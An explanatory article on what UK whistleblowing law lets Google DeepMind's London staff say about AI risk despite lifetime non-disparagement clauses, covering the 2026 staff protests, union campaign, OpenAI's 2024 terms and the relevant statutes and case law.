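# What UK law lets Google DeepMind's London staff say about AI risk despite non-disparagement clauses

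## The contract clause, the November 2026 report and the basic law

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It began as an independent London company, which Google bought in 2014, and still has its headquarters in London. Some of its staff have signed employment contracts with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. The clause has no end date, so on paper it binds them for life, even after they leave.

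On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that UK staff were protesting against the clause because it could keep them from warning the public about the technology they build. A UK statute has, since 1999, protected certain warnings by workers and overridden any contract term that forbids them. What DeepMind's staff may say about AI risk depends on which statements that statute protects and how far the clause is enforceable against the rest.

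### How the dispute started

The protest grew out of a resignation over military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route power through the electricity grid more efficiently. She turned against the company over two of Google's deals. One was Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn agreement from 2021 for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. The other was a classified agreement with the Pentagon, announced in late April 2026, which lets the US military use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".

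*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) gives Liguori's account of how she first tried to change things from inside. In August 2025 she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Nimbus. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss it in a team meeting. She then shared news articles in internal channels, and those containing the word "genocide" were removed under a policy against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal, without success. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using up sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October 2026.

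The BBC ran her account the next day. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the BBC's report, she said the clause in principle bars her from criticising Google for as long as she lives. But she thought it important that people know these things, and she did not consider talking about facts to be criticism. She told Breese that being fired had never worried her much, but "being sued by Google is different". In *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (Ette Media, 2026), a write-up of a podcast interview, she urged others to speak as well and argued that the limits staff perceive differ from the real ones.

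A second DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had resigned earlier in October. His complaint overlapped with hers but dealt more with AI safety. As 王 relays it, Kirsch thought Google's governance and oversight were too weak for deploying AI responsibly in military and classified settings, and for later developing superintelligence safely. He also believed Google had little power to control or veto what the Pentagon does with its models. On 21 October he posted on X that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and AI in warfare because of their contracts.

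Biddle distinguished Liguori from researchers who have quit other laboratories for fear that AI will one day turn on humanity, because Liguori objected to contracts already in force. That is mostly right, although her resignation letter also attacked the race to deploy AI agents in general. The contract clause covers both subjects in the same way, but whistleblowing law distinguishes between them because it classifies warnings by subject.

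After the two departures, UK colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same kind of term, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), which draws on the Post's reporting.

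The Post's reporters had seen only one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google's reply confirms that the clause exists, since Google would otherwise have no reason to promise not to enforce it or to take part of it out of new contracts. But one contract and two interviews show little about how common the clause is.

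### What Google has said, and what is not public

According to Breese, an executive told UK staff that Google will not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. Other accounts of this assurance differ slightly, in ways that could matter to a lawyer. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the fullest second-hand account, reports that Google *does not* apply the restriction to former employees, which describes a practice. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that the company *doesn't plan* to enforce it, which is weaker still. Whether any of these statements would bind Google in court is a separate question of enforceability.

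A Google spokesperson also told the Post that the company had recently removed the section that extended the ban on criticism beyond the end of employment from its contracts for new hires. Contracts that staff have already signed are unchanged. The protesters want those contracts changed because an executive's assurance leaves them unsure where they stand.

Google's spokesperson also told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," and pointed to internal channels for raising concerns. Google had given the BBC a similar answer in October, adding that it has strict policies against retaliation.

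Neither change helps staff who want to criticise Google publicly while they still work there. The assurance covers only people who leave, and the new contracts, as Radar Digital describes them, drop only the part that applies after employment ends.

Google has not disclosed how many DeepMind employees the lifetime restriction binds. A union bid that Fortune (2026) covered in May would have represented about 1,000 staff tied to the London office, but nothing shows that all of them signed the clause, and former staff bound by it would add to the total.

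The full wording of the clause is not public either. A lawyer would want to see it first, to check whether the ban covers only Google or also its executives, products and customers, and whether "criticism" includes unflattering statements of fact. The lawyer would also look for a carve-out, a sentence saying that the contract doesn't prevent the employee from making disclosures protected by whistleblowing law. Employers' lawyers in the UK often add one. The statute applies either way, but an engineer who has never heard of it won't learn about the protection from a contract without a carve-out.

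### Confidentiality, disparagement and loyalty

Much of the coverage wrongly calls the non-disparagement clause a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), including the A.V. Club in its headline and Breese in passing. The distinction matters because a duty to keep secrets and a duty not to criticise restrict different statements.

A confidentiality clause, or NDA in the strict sense, forbids disclosing specified or secret information, whether or not it flatters the company. Suppose a DeepMind engineer tells a friend at another company, "Our next model beats every rival on the internal tests." She breaches the clause even though she is praising the model, because the test results are confidential.

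A non-disparagement clause, by contrast, prohibits criticism whether or not it reveals anything confidential. For example, the statement "Google was wrong to sell its AI to the Pentagon" breaches the clause even though newspapers had reported the agreement by the end of April.

Liguori's distinction between stating facts and criticising is harder to place legally, because a statement of fact can also be damaging. "Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 2026" is a neutral fact that few lawyers would call disparagement. But she also told Ette Media that Google had gone into Nimbus after warnings, from inside the company and from an outside consultancy, that the contract could facilitate human rights violations. If Google sued her for libel over that statement, she could defend herself by proving it true. Truth is not automatically a defence to a claim for breach of contract, because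 a person can promise not to say things that are true. Whether she made such a promise depends on the wording of the clause.

The third restriction is a duty to serve the employer faithfully, which English judges read into every employment contract. It is usually called the duty of fidelity or loyalty. A serving engineer who tells a customer "Don't buy Gemini, Anthropic's model is safer" breaches that duty even if her written contract doesn't mention criticism. The duty does not cover every complaint, and its limits are vague, but openly damaging the employer's business while employed there is a fairly clear breach.

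This duty largely ends when the job does. The leading case, *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, from the 1980s, concerned a sales manager who left a poultry firm and set up a rival business. The Court of Appeal held that a former employee must still keep trade secrets and similarly sensitive information confidential, but may use the ordinary knowledge that came with the job. That remaining duty does not stop a former employee from disparaging the old firm, nor does it stop the engineer who could not recommend Anthropic's model while employed from recommending it after she leaves.

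A lifetime non-disparagement clause takes that freedom away. It makes the duty that serving staff already owe somewhat broader and more certain, but it also restricts leavers, on whom the ordinary law places almost no restriction. Google has dropped the restriction on leavers from new contracts and says it will not enforce it under the old ones.

One remark can break all three at once. A serving researcher who tells a newspaper "Our own tests showed the model was unsafe and management released it anyway" has disclosed an internal result, criticised the company and harmed it while employed there. Google could discipline or dismiss her, sue her for damages, or ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding her to repeat the statement. Google can't dismiss someone who has already left, so only the court claims remain. Liguori worried about those because she was leaving.

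### The statutory exception

Parliament made an exception to these restrictions in the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added Part IVA to the Employment Rights Act 1996 (ERA 1996). A worker makes a "qualifying disclosure" if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger listed in section 43B, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. It becomes a "protected disclosure" if she makes it to someone the ERA 1996 allows and meets the requirements for that recipient, which are stricter for regulators than for her employer and stricter still for the press. The employer may not then dismiss her for it or subject her to a detriment, which means harm short of dismissal. Section 43J also makes any term in an agreement between worker and employer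 void "in so far as it purports to preclude the worker from making a protected ...".

Section 43J makes a clause void only "in so far as" it purports to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Whether the rest of the clause is enforceable depends on other rules.

Outside that exception, UK law gives an employee of a private company no general right to speak. People in England may say whatever no law or contract forbids. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 brought into domestic law, protects freedom of expression, but it binds public authorities, and Google is not one. Courts are public authorities, so free expression can still count when a company asks a judge to silence someone. But an employee cannot answer the clause simply by citing a right to free speech, as she might if she worked for a government department.

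Whether the law protects a warning depends on its content and its recipient, not just its importance. Suppose a DeepMind researcher finds that colleagues have hidden a test result showing that a product endangers its users' health, and she reports this to her manager. The content is on the statutory list and her manager is the easiest recipient to justify, so Google may not punish her for the report and no clause can forbid it. If she instead writes on X that the race to superintelligence is reckless and that Google should drop out of it, the law treats her post as an opinion about company policy, addressed to the whole world. She would have great difficulty bringing it within Part IVA, even though many readers would think it the more important warning.

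Most of what AI researchers want to say in public falls between these two cases. In complaining about the Pentagon agreement, for example, Kirsch says that Google cannot veto the military's use of its models, which is a factual claim that documents could confirm or refute. Kirsch also concludes that Google's oversight is therefore too weak to be safe, which is a judgement about harm that may never happen.

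## What Google, its staff and campaigners for reform each argue

Google has said little in public about the clause, so the best case for it has to come mostly from what employers usually argue. The staff have explained their views more fully, though mostly through two anonymous employees and Liguori, who resigned over military contracts. The campaigners for reform began with OpenAI, and many want to change the law as well as the contracts.

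### Google's case

Google says that it encourages open discussion of safety, that staff can raise concerns internally, and that it doesn't enforce the clause against people who have left. This amounts to an argument that the clause does little harm in practice, because a researcher who is worried about a model can tell the people with the power to fix it, or resign and tell the public.

Google's statements quoted in the press don't explain why it wanted a lifetime ban on criticism, so what follows is a reconstruction of the general case for such terms. First, an employer can argue that public criticism tends to force out secrets, even those a confidentiality clause already covers. Suppose there were no ban and a former researcher wrote that the safety tests on a new Gemini model were a sham. Google could rebut her properly only by publishing the tests, which might show rivals how it trains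 the model and show attackers which tricks get past its safeguards. If Google stayed silent, many readers would believe her because she had worked there.

Libel law would not help Google much. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a company must show that the statement caused it serious financial loss or is likely to, and a critic has a defence if she gave an honest opinion that the facts could support. Neither rule applies to a claim for breach of contract, although Google would still have to prove a loss to recover more than token damages.

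An employer can also argue that the clause protects colleagues, because safety reviews work better when a researcher can write "I think we should delay this launch" without worrying that a teammate will later cite it as proof that management was reckless.

The best argument probably rests on the statute. Section 43J already makes the clause void where it would prevent a protected disclosure, so the clause can stop only remarks that Parliament chose not to protect. On this view, the clause gives Google only some protection from insults and arguments over policy.

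These arguments support a temporary ban on disparagement better than a lifelong one. Google also protects its know-how with non-compete clauses, which stop leavers from joining a rival for a time. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025), citing former employees who spoke to Business Insider, reports that DeepMind's non-competes last up to 12 months and that some leavers received their salary throughout. If a year is long enough to keep a researcher's knowledge from a competitor, it is hard to see why her criticism should still be dangerous thirty years later. Google may now agree, since its new contracts no longer ban leavers from disparaging it.

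The value of the internal channels is also open to doubt. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes a campaign inside the company, first against selling cloud services to parts of the US Department of Homeland Security and then against the Pentagon agreement. The campaign failed, as Liguori's internal efforts had. Google could fairly answer that a channel for raising concerns does not give staff a veto, and that both researchers were objecting to business decisions rather than reporting a fault in a model.

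According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, and critics fear that the team will lose access and independence. A team further from the researchers may be slower to hear about safety problems, though the move doesn't by itself close any reporting channel.

Staff also have to know that a channel exists. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, surveyed employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. Most did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with the group's founder, Karl Koch. The finding covers the industry in general, so DeepMind's staff may be better or worse informed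 than most.

### The staff's case

One of the anonymous employees responded to Google's assurance by telling the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

Suppose a former researcher thinks there is a one in fifty chance that Google would sue her over an article, and that defending the case would cost £200,000. Her expected cost is only £4,000, but she would actually either pay nothing or lose her savings, and she gains little personally by publishing. Many sensible people in her position would keep quiet without Google sending them a letter, so the clause may deter people even if Google has never enforced it.

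A later executive might also take a different view of enforcement, whereas deleting the words from signed contracts would settle the matter for good.

Nobody knows how many warnings the clause has suppressed, and perhaps nobody can, since articles that people decided not to write can't be counted. The evidence is what a few employees say about themselves and their colleagues. Liguori and Kirsch both spoke out despite the clause, but only as they left.

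The employees' second argument is that the public "wants to know and deserves to know", in the words of one employee quoted by Wilkins. The same employee said that people often have no other way of finding out about harms from AI. Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but they can't see the results of pre-release tests or read a classified contract.

This argument applies less to the non-disparagement clause than it seems to, because it is the confidentiality clause that keeps test results and contracts secret. If Google removed the ban on criticism, a researcher would still have to keep them secret unless the whistleblowing statute protected her. The gain to the public would be expert judgement about facts that are already known.

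Criticism from staff could still be very valuable. After newspapers reported that the Pentagon could use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", a DeepMind employee told WIRED that the phrase was "vague enough to be effectively meaningless". Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026) repeats the remark and adds that the employee stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. The comment revealed no secret, but it told readers how someone who builds these systems understood the contract's main limit. A ban on criticism would cover this kind of remark.

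Liguori, by contrast, told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that "criticism is not disparagement." Steinhorn, who reports that Liguori shared the employment agreement when she resigned, describes the clause as a ban on sharing negative opinions about DeepMind, which would cover honest criticism too. If "disparagement" meant only false or malicious attacks, Liguori would have a good point and the clause would be fairly mild. Liguori also says she looked into other frontier laboratories and found none with such a restrictive term. Nobody else appears to have published this comparison.

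The staff may soon get what they want. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that Google is looking to amend the lifetime clauses in existing contracts, but her article, which is sympathetic to the staff, does not attribute this to a Google spokesperson or give a date. If Google deleted only the words that apply after employment, existing staff would just be in the same position as new hires.

### The union campaign at DeepMind

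The protest over the clause overlaps with an older campaign for a trade union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, dates that campaign to February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. The organisers want the pledge restored and Google to end its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries.

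In May 2026 DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the CWU and a second union, Unite, as representatives of staff. Only CWU members took part, as Nolan (2026) notes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion across DeepMind as a whole.

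Two of the demands would give staff more options when they think a project is dangerous. An independent body overseeing ethics would let them take an objection to somebody outside management, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds would let them act on it without resigning. Neither Nolan nor the union's announcement lists whistleblower protection or the non-disparagement clause among the demands. The clause did not become a public issue until October.

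Google turned down voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the public body that mediates in workplace disputes, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). John Chadfield, the union's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. A DeepMind spokesperson, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had acted in good faith throughout and had listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who didn't.

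On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order an employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. When they applied, organisers expected the vote within months, and on 1 December Steinhorn said it was coming "soon", but neither account gives a date. The ballot would cover roughly 1,000 people according to Bot Mutiny and 1,200 according to Steinhorn.

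Even if the unions win recognition, the company will not have to bargain over all their demands. In May a DeepMind spokesperson described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). Steinhorn reports that the company now argues it would have to negotiate only on those subjects. The company is right, because when the committee imposes recognition, the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 requires bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and over anything else only if the employer agrees. An ethics body, a right to refuse work and the wording of a non-disparagement clause all fall outside those three subjects.

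The unions would then have to rely on pressure. Steinhorn's interviewees think they have plenty, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company fears losing them. Liguori mentioned strikes but said staff are not close to one. A strike over the clause would be easier to defend legally than one over the Pentagon agreement, because the law protects industrial action that is mainly about matters such as terms of employment. So far, Google has made concessions on the clause after two resignations and a few weeks of bad publicity, without recognising a union.

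Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google is letting a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices under a new legal right of access.

### OpenAI's 2024 terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

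OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

DeepMind's clause, like OpenAI's, lasts for life. But it is part of the employment contract people sign when they join, and no report suggests that Google has threatened anyone's shares over it. OpenAI released its former staff from their clause, while Google has left its clause in place but said it won't enforce it.

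On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter headed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, several of them anonymous. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had left it. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that people have earned. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* led its coverage with this request.
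2. Companies should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Staff should be free to raise concerns about risks in public too, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The DeepMind protesters want to be able to criticise. The fourth request goes much further, because the signatories also wanted protection for disclosing secrets as a last resort.

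They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, a company might release a new model even though its tests show the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If no law limits what the model may do, an employee who reports this may have no breach of the law to point to, even though she knew about the danger before anyone outside the company. Coventry University has published a version of this argument, in which insiders provide "real-time governance" because they can spot a problem during development, while outside regulators usually act after the damage is done.

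The argument fits the United States better than Britain. Because section 43B also covers dangers to health and safety, a UK employee doesn't always need to show that anyone broke the law. Reformers can still argue that a general statute from 1998 handles speculative or very large risks badly. The usual objection to extending protection further is that staff disagree about AI risk all the time. If the law protected every sincere warning about lawful conduct, a company could hardly stop an employee from publicly attacking any product launch she thought premature.

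The signatories addressed companies, but much of the later effort went into legislation. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* records that US senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 because no federal law specifically protected disclosures about AI safety. California passed SB 53 the same year. The EU planned to extend its whistleblowing rules to AI from 2026, but those rules don't apply to contracts in London because the UK has left the EU.

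The letter did not end the practice at DeepMind. Liguori had joined in 2023 on a contract with a lifetime clause. More than two years after Nanda and Kumar signed the letter, her colleagues were still asking for the first of its four commitments.

### Where the three positions part

Some of this disagreement is about what Google ought to do. The rest turns on five questions about the law:

1. Which warnings does the statute protect? Google's best argument assumes that Parliament's list covers the warnings that matter. The reformers deny it, and complaints about military contracts are a hard test for both.
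2. Who may hear a warning? Google points to its internal channels, while the employees who spoke to the Post want to reach the public. The letter's signatories stood in between: they accepted that staff should first use an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, once a company had an adequate one.
3. What does the clause still forbid once section 43J has cut it back? If a court would refuse to enforce the rest against a former employee, Google loses little by deleting it, and staff have less to fear than they think.
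4. Do the remedies work? A right to compensation is a poor answer to intimidation if few whistleblowers ever collect it.
5. Does AI need its own whistleblowing law? The reformers generally think so. The DeepMind protesters have asked for something that Google could grant without any new law, and the case for Google implies that the existing statute is enough.

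## Which warnings about AI count as whistleblowing in UK law

A warning about AI counts as whistleblowing only if it is a qualifying disclosure, so its subject must be on the list in section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. The full list is:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- sexual harassment
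- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of the other matters

The list has included sexual harassment since 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's factsheet *Employment Rights Act 2025*. It covers past, present and likely future events. The wrongdoer can be anyone, so a DeepMind researcher could make a qualifying disclosure about a customer or a rival laboratory.

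Unethical conduct is not on the list. In June 2019 a parliamentary group recommended protecting disclosures about "any harmful violation of integrity and ethics, even when not criminal or illegal", according to *Whistleblowing Law and Practice* (Lewis, Bowers and colleagues, 2020). Parliament did not adopt this recommendation when it added sexual harassment to the list. A warning about AI will therefore usually have to concern a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to people or a cover-up.

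### Information and opinion

The leading case on what counts as information is the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Karen Kilraine, who worked for the council, complained in a letter to a manager of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour" towards her. The court held that this was too vague, because a disclosure needs enough specific facts to be capable of tending to show something on the list.

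In the judges' hospital example, "You are not complying with health and safety requirements" is too general by itself, but "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" is information. The general statement would qualify if the worker made it while pointing at used needles lying around the ward, because the context supplies the missing facts.

By the same reasoning, "Gemini gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent in 14 of 50 test runs" would pass, but "Gemini isn't safe" would not. If a researcher emailed her manager "this isn't safe" with the test results attached, the email would probably pass too, although she would have to explain the context if she later brought a claim.

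An expert's estimate can also be information. In *Western Union Payment Services Ltd v Anastasiou* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2014), a sales director had told an internal investigator that the company was unlikely to reach its target of 10,000 new outlets by the end of the year. He put the chance at 30% with the existing sales force and 70% if the company outsourced the selling. Executives had already told investment analysts that they expected to reach the target. The appeal tribunal rejected Western Union's argument that he had only given an opinion. This helps AI researchers, who can often offer only an estimate.

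Lewis and Bowers (2018), in *Whistling to no avail*, imagine a nurse who tells managers that a named doctor is putting patients at risk, but who wants a meeting about confidentiality before giving details. Under a strict reading of *Kilraine*, the nurse might have no protection if the hospital punished him before the meeting. They argue that the courts should count the nurse's belief itself as information and leave the reasonableness test to weed out weak claims. That approach seems better suited to early warnings, but a researcher can avoid the problem by putting the facts in her first message.

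Under section 43L of the same Act, telling someone a fact they already know counts as disclosing it, so a researcher who draws her manager's attention to a test result already on the company's internal dashboard has still made a disclosure.

### Reasonable belief

A worker who makes a reasonable mistake about the law can still be protected as a whistleblower, the Court of Appeal held in 2007 in *Babula v Waltham Forest College*. A college teacher had reported another lecturer's remarks, believing they were a criminal incitement to hatred. Personnel Today reported that the employment tribunal threw out his claim because the remarks concerned religion, and incitement to religious hatred was not yet an offence. The Court of Appeal reinstated the claim. The director of a whistleblowing charity told the Law Gazette that the earlier approach had in effect required employees to take legal advice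 before speaking.

The same goes for mistakes about facts. Suppose a DeepMind engineer reports that a model has stopped refusing to discuss explosives, but she was looking at a deliberately weakened research version. Her belief was probably reasonable if she had seen no sign of this, but probably not if she ignored a label identifying the file as a research version.

A whistleblower's expertise can strengthen or weaken their case. In *Hall v Paragon Finance plc* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal repeated an earlier ruling that insiders' views deserve respect because they know more than outsiders, but that a tribunal should judge those views by what a person in their position would reasonably believe. Hall, a junior auditor at a lender, thought its accounts broke accounting standards. His employer answered that colleagues with decades of experience disagreed and that KPMG, the external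 auditor, had approved the accounts. The judge accepted that a tribunal could consider such context when deciding whether Hall's belief was reasonable.

Google could make the same argument about a junior researcher if senior colleagues had examined and rejected her safety concerns. The argument would be fairly good if they had rerun the test and explained the result, but poor if they had only told her that the launch date was fixed.

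Lewis and Bowers also point to the phrase "tends to show", which means a worker doesn't need to believe that her information proves a danger. An engineer who sees alarming results from one test can report them without knowing whether another team has already fixed the fault.

### Public interest

Parliament added the public interest requirement in 2013, mainly to exclude private quarrels about a worker's own contract. The main case on it is *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2017. Nurmohamed, a director at an estate agency, complained that the company was misstating its accounts to reduce the commission of about 100 senior managers, including him. He was mostly worried about his own pay, but the court held that his complaint could still be in the public interest.

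The judges looked at how many people the wrongdoing affected and how seriously, whether it was deliberate, and who the wrongdoer was. A warning that a widely used AI model could injure people should pass easily on all these grounds. A complaint that Google had given one research team less computing time than it promised would probably fail, even if the promise was legally binding.

Under *Chesterton*, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest, but this need not be her main reason for making it. Since 2013 she has not had to act in good faith either, though a tribunal can reduce her compensation if she didn't. A researcher's report of a dangerous fault can still count as whistleblowing even if she made it partly to embarrass Google over its military contracts.

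### Whether a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough

Many AI researchers worry about disasters that they think are improbable. Section 43B covers future events only if they are "likely", and the case usually cited on the meaning of that word is unfavourable to warnings of this kind.

The Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures* recounts that Kraus, a human resources consultant, advised a director of a client company that its planned redundancies could breach employment law. The client ended the arrangement, and Kraus claimed that his advice was the reason. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected the claim in *Kraus v Penna*. It held that a possible breach was not enough and that "likely" meant "more probable than not", according to CaseMine's summary of *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor*. If that test applied to an AI catastrophe itself, an estimated probability of 5% would not meet it.

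But the test probably doesn't apply to the catastrophe itself. Kraus was predicting a breach of a legal obligation, so his information had to tend to show that a breach was likely. For danger, the Act requires that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Endangering people means exposing them to a risk of harm, whether or not the harm follows. Someone who drives past a school at 90 miles an hour endangers the children even if the chance of hitting one is well below 5%.

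Suppose there is an 80% chance that Google will release a model next month, and a 5% chance that the model, once released, will help someone kill thousands of people. The chance of catastrophe is only 4%, but the chance that people will be endangered is 80%, because the release would expose everyone within the model's reach to a serious risk. If Google has already released the model, people are already in danger, and there is no need to show that danger is "likely".

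*Bailey v Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited*, the case on which the *Kraus* tribunal relied, supports this distinction. It concerned a rule against giving a worker a load "so heavy as to be likely to cause injury". The Court of Appeal found a clear risk of injury but did not find that injury was likely. Parliament applied "likely" to the injury in that rule, but to the endangering in section 43B.

A tribunal could still find that some risks are too small or too speculative to count as danger, since almost every product carries some risk. No reported case appears to set a minimum. Severity ought to matter as well as probability, because almost everyone would call a bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing dangerous, while a 5% chance of a mild headache would hardly qualify.

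Because the test is reasonable belief, a researcher who reasonably thinks a disaster is 60% likely satisfies even the strict reading of *Kraus*, whether or not the tribunal agrees with her. A colleague who wrote "5%" after looking at the same evidence can't later claim that she thought disaster probable. If "likely" applied to the catastrophe, the law would therefore protect the more alarmist researcher but not the more careful one, which is another reason to doubt that reading.

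Later cases have weakened *Kraus* without clearly replacing its reading of "likely". *Babula* overturned a separate part of it, the requirement that the offence or legal duty actually exist. In *SCA Packaging Ltd v Boyle* in 2009, the House of Lords rejected "more likely than not" as the meaning of "likely" in disability law and preferred "could well happen". According to a summary by the law firm Thompsons, the judges reasoned that predicting the future is different from finding past facts, and that people are better at judging whether a risk deserves sensible precautions than whether it exceeds 50%. The At Work Partnership reported that the Employment Appeal Tribunal went further in *Taylor v Ladbrokes*, accepting that even a "small possibility" could be enough when predicting the course of an illness.

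Child protection law offers an even closer parallel. In *Re H* (1996), the House of Lords held that a child is "likely to suffer significant harm" if there is a real possibility of harm that a court could not sensibly ignore, given the gravity of the feared harm. On that reading, a small chance of a huge disaster could count as "likely".

These decisions all interpret other statutes, and no appeal judge appears to have adopted them in a whistleblowing case. An employment tribunal would normally follow *Kraus*, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal could depart from that ruling, which was its own. A researcher's lawyer would do better to argue first that people are already in danger, or soon will be, and to use the disability and child protection cases as a fallback.

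Even if that argument succeeds, a 5% estimate needs supporting evidence. Anastasiou's 30% estimate drew on his daily work with the sales force and concerned a target less than six months away. A researcher who has tested a particular model and estimates a 5% chance that it would help an amateur build a biological weapon is in a similar position. A researcher who estimates a 5% chance that AI in general will wipe out humanity this century has a much harder case, because she may have no information about any particular product, plan or employer that tends to show that risk. Her belief might be reasonable because many well-informed people share it, but a widely held forecast still lacks the specific factual content that *Kilraine* requires.

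### Breaking a legal obligation

A researcher can avoid much of this argument by showing that somebody has broken a legal duty. The UK has no general AI statute, but older laws apply to AI companies. For example, a laboratory may breach data protection law if it trains a model on people's medical records without a lawful basis, or breach a contract if it promises customers a safeguard it never built.

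The most useful older law may be section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires an employer, as far as reasonably practicable, to run its business without exposing people other than its employees to health and safety risks. In 1993 the Court of Appeal applied this to London's Science Museum, where dangerous bacteria had been found in a cooling system. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, because exposing the public to the possibility of danger was enough. A researcher could argue that releasing a model with a known, fixable fault breaches the same duty, even if a disaster is improbable. Nobody appears to have made this argument about AI software, so she would be relying on *Babula* to protect her if a court later disagreed.

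Under section 43B(2), a warning can count as whistleblowing wherever the wrongdoing happens and whichever country's law applies to it. Two foreign statutes are especially relevant to DeepMind.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. If a London researcher reasonably believes that Google has hidden a serious incident from the EU's AI Office, she can rely on that breach in a British tribunal.

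SB 53, a 2025 California statute, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules almost certainly cover Google, given its size and the computing power it uses to train models. Section 43B covers warnings that "a person" has broken a legal obligation, so the offender could be Google's American company even if the researcher's contract is with a British one. This applies whether or not SB 53's own whistleblower protections reach London.

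SB 53 also changes the status of voluntary safety promises. Google publishes a Frontier Safety Framework, which describes capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous and how the company plans to respond. Under English law, breaking a purely voluntary promise does not breach a legal obligation. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* that conduct may be "immoral, undesirable or in breach of guidance" without breaching a legal obligation. Korshunova, a broker, had objected when her managing director used her computer login to deal with a client without identifying himself. She thought this was wrong, but she hadn't shown a reasonable belief that it was unlawful.

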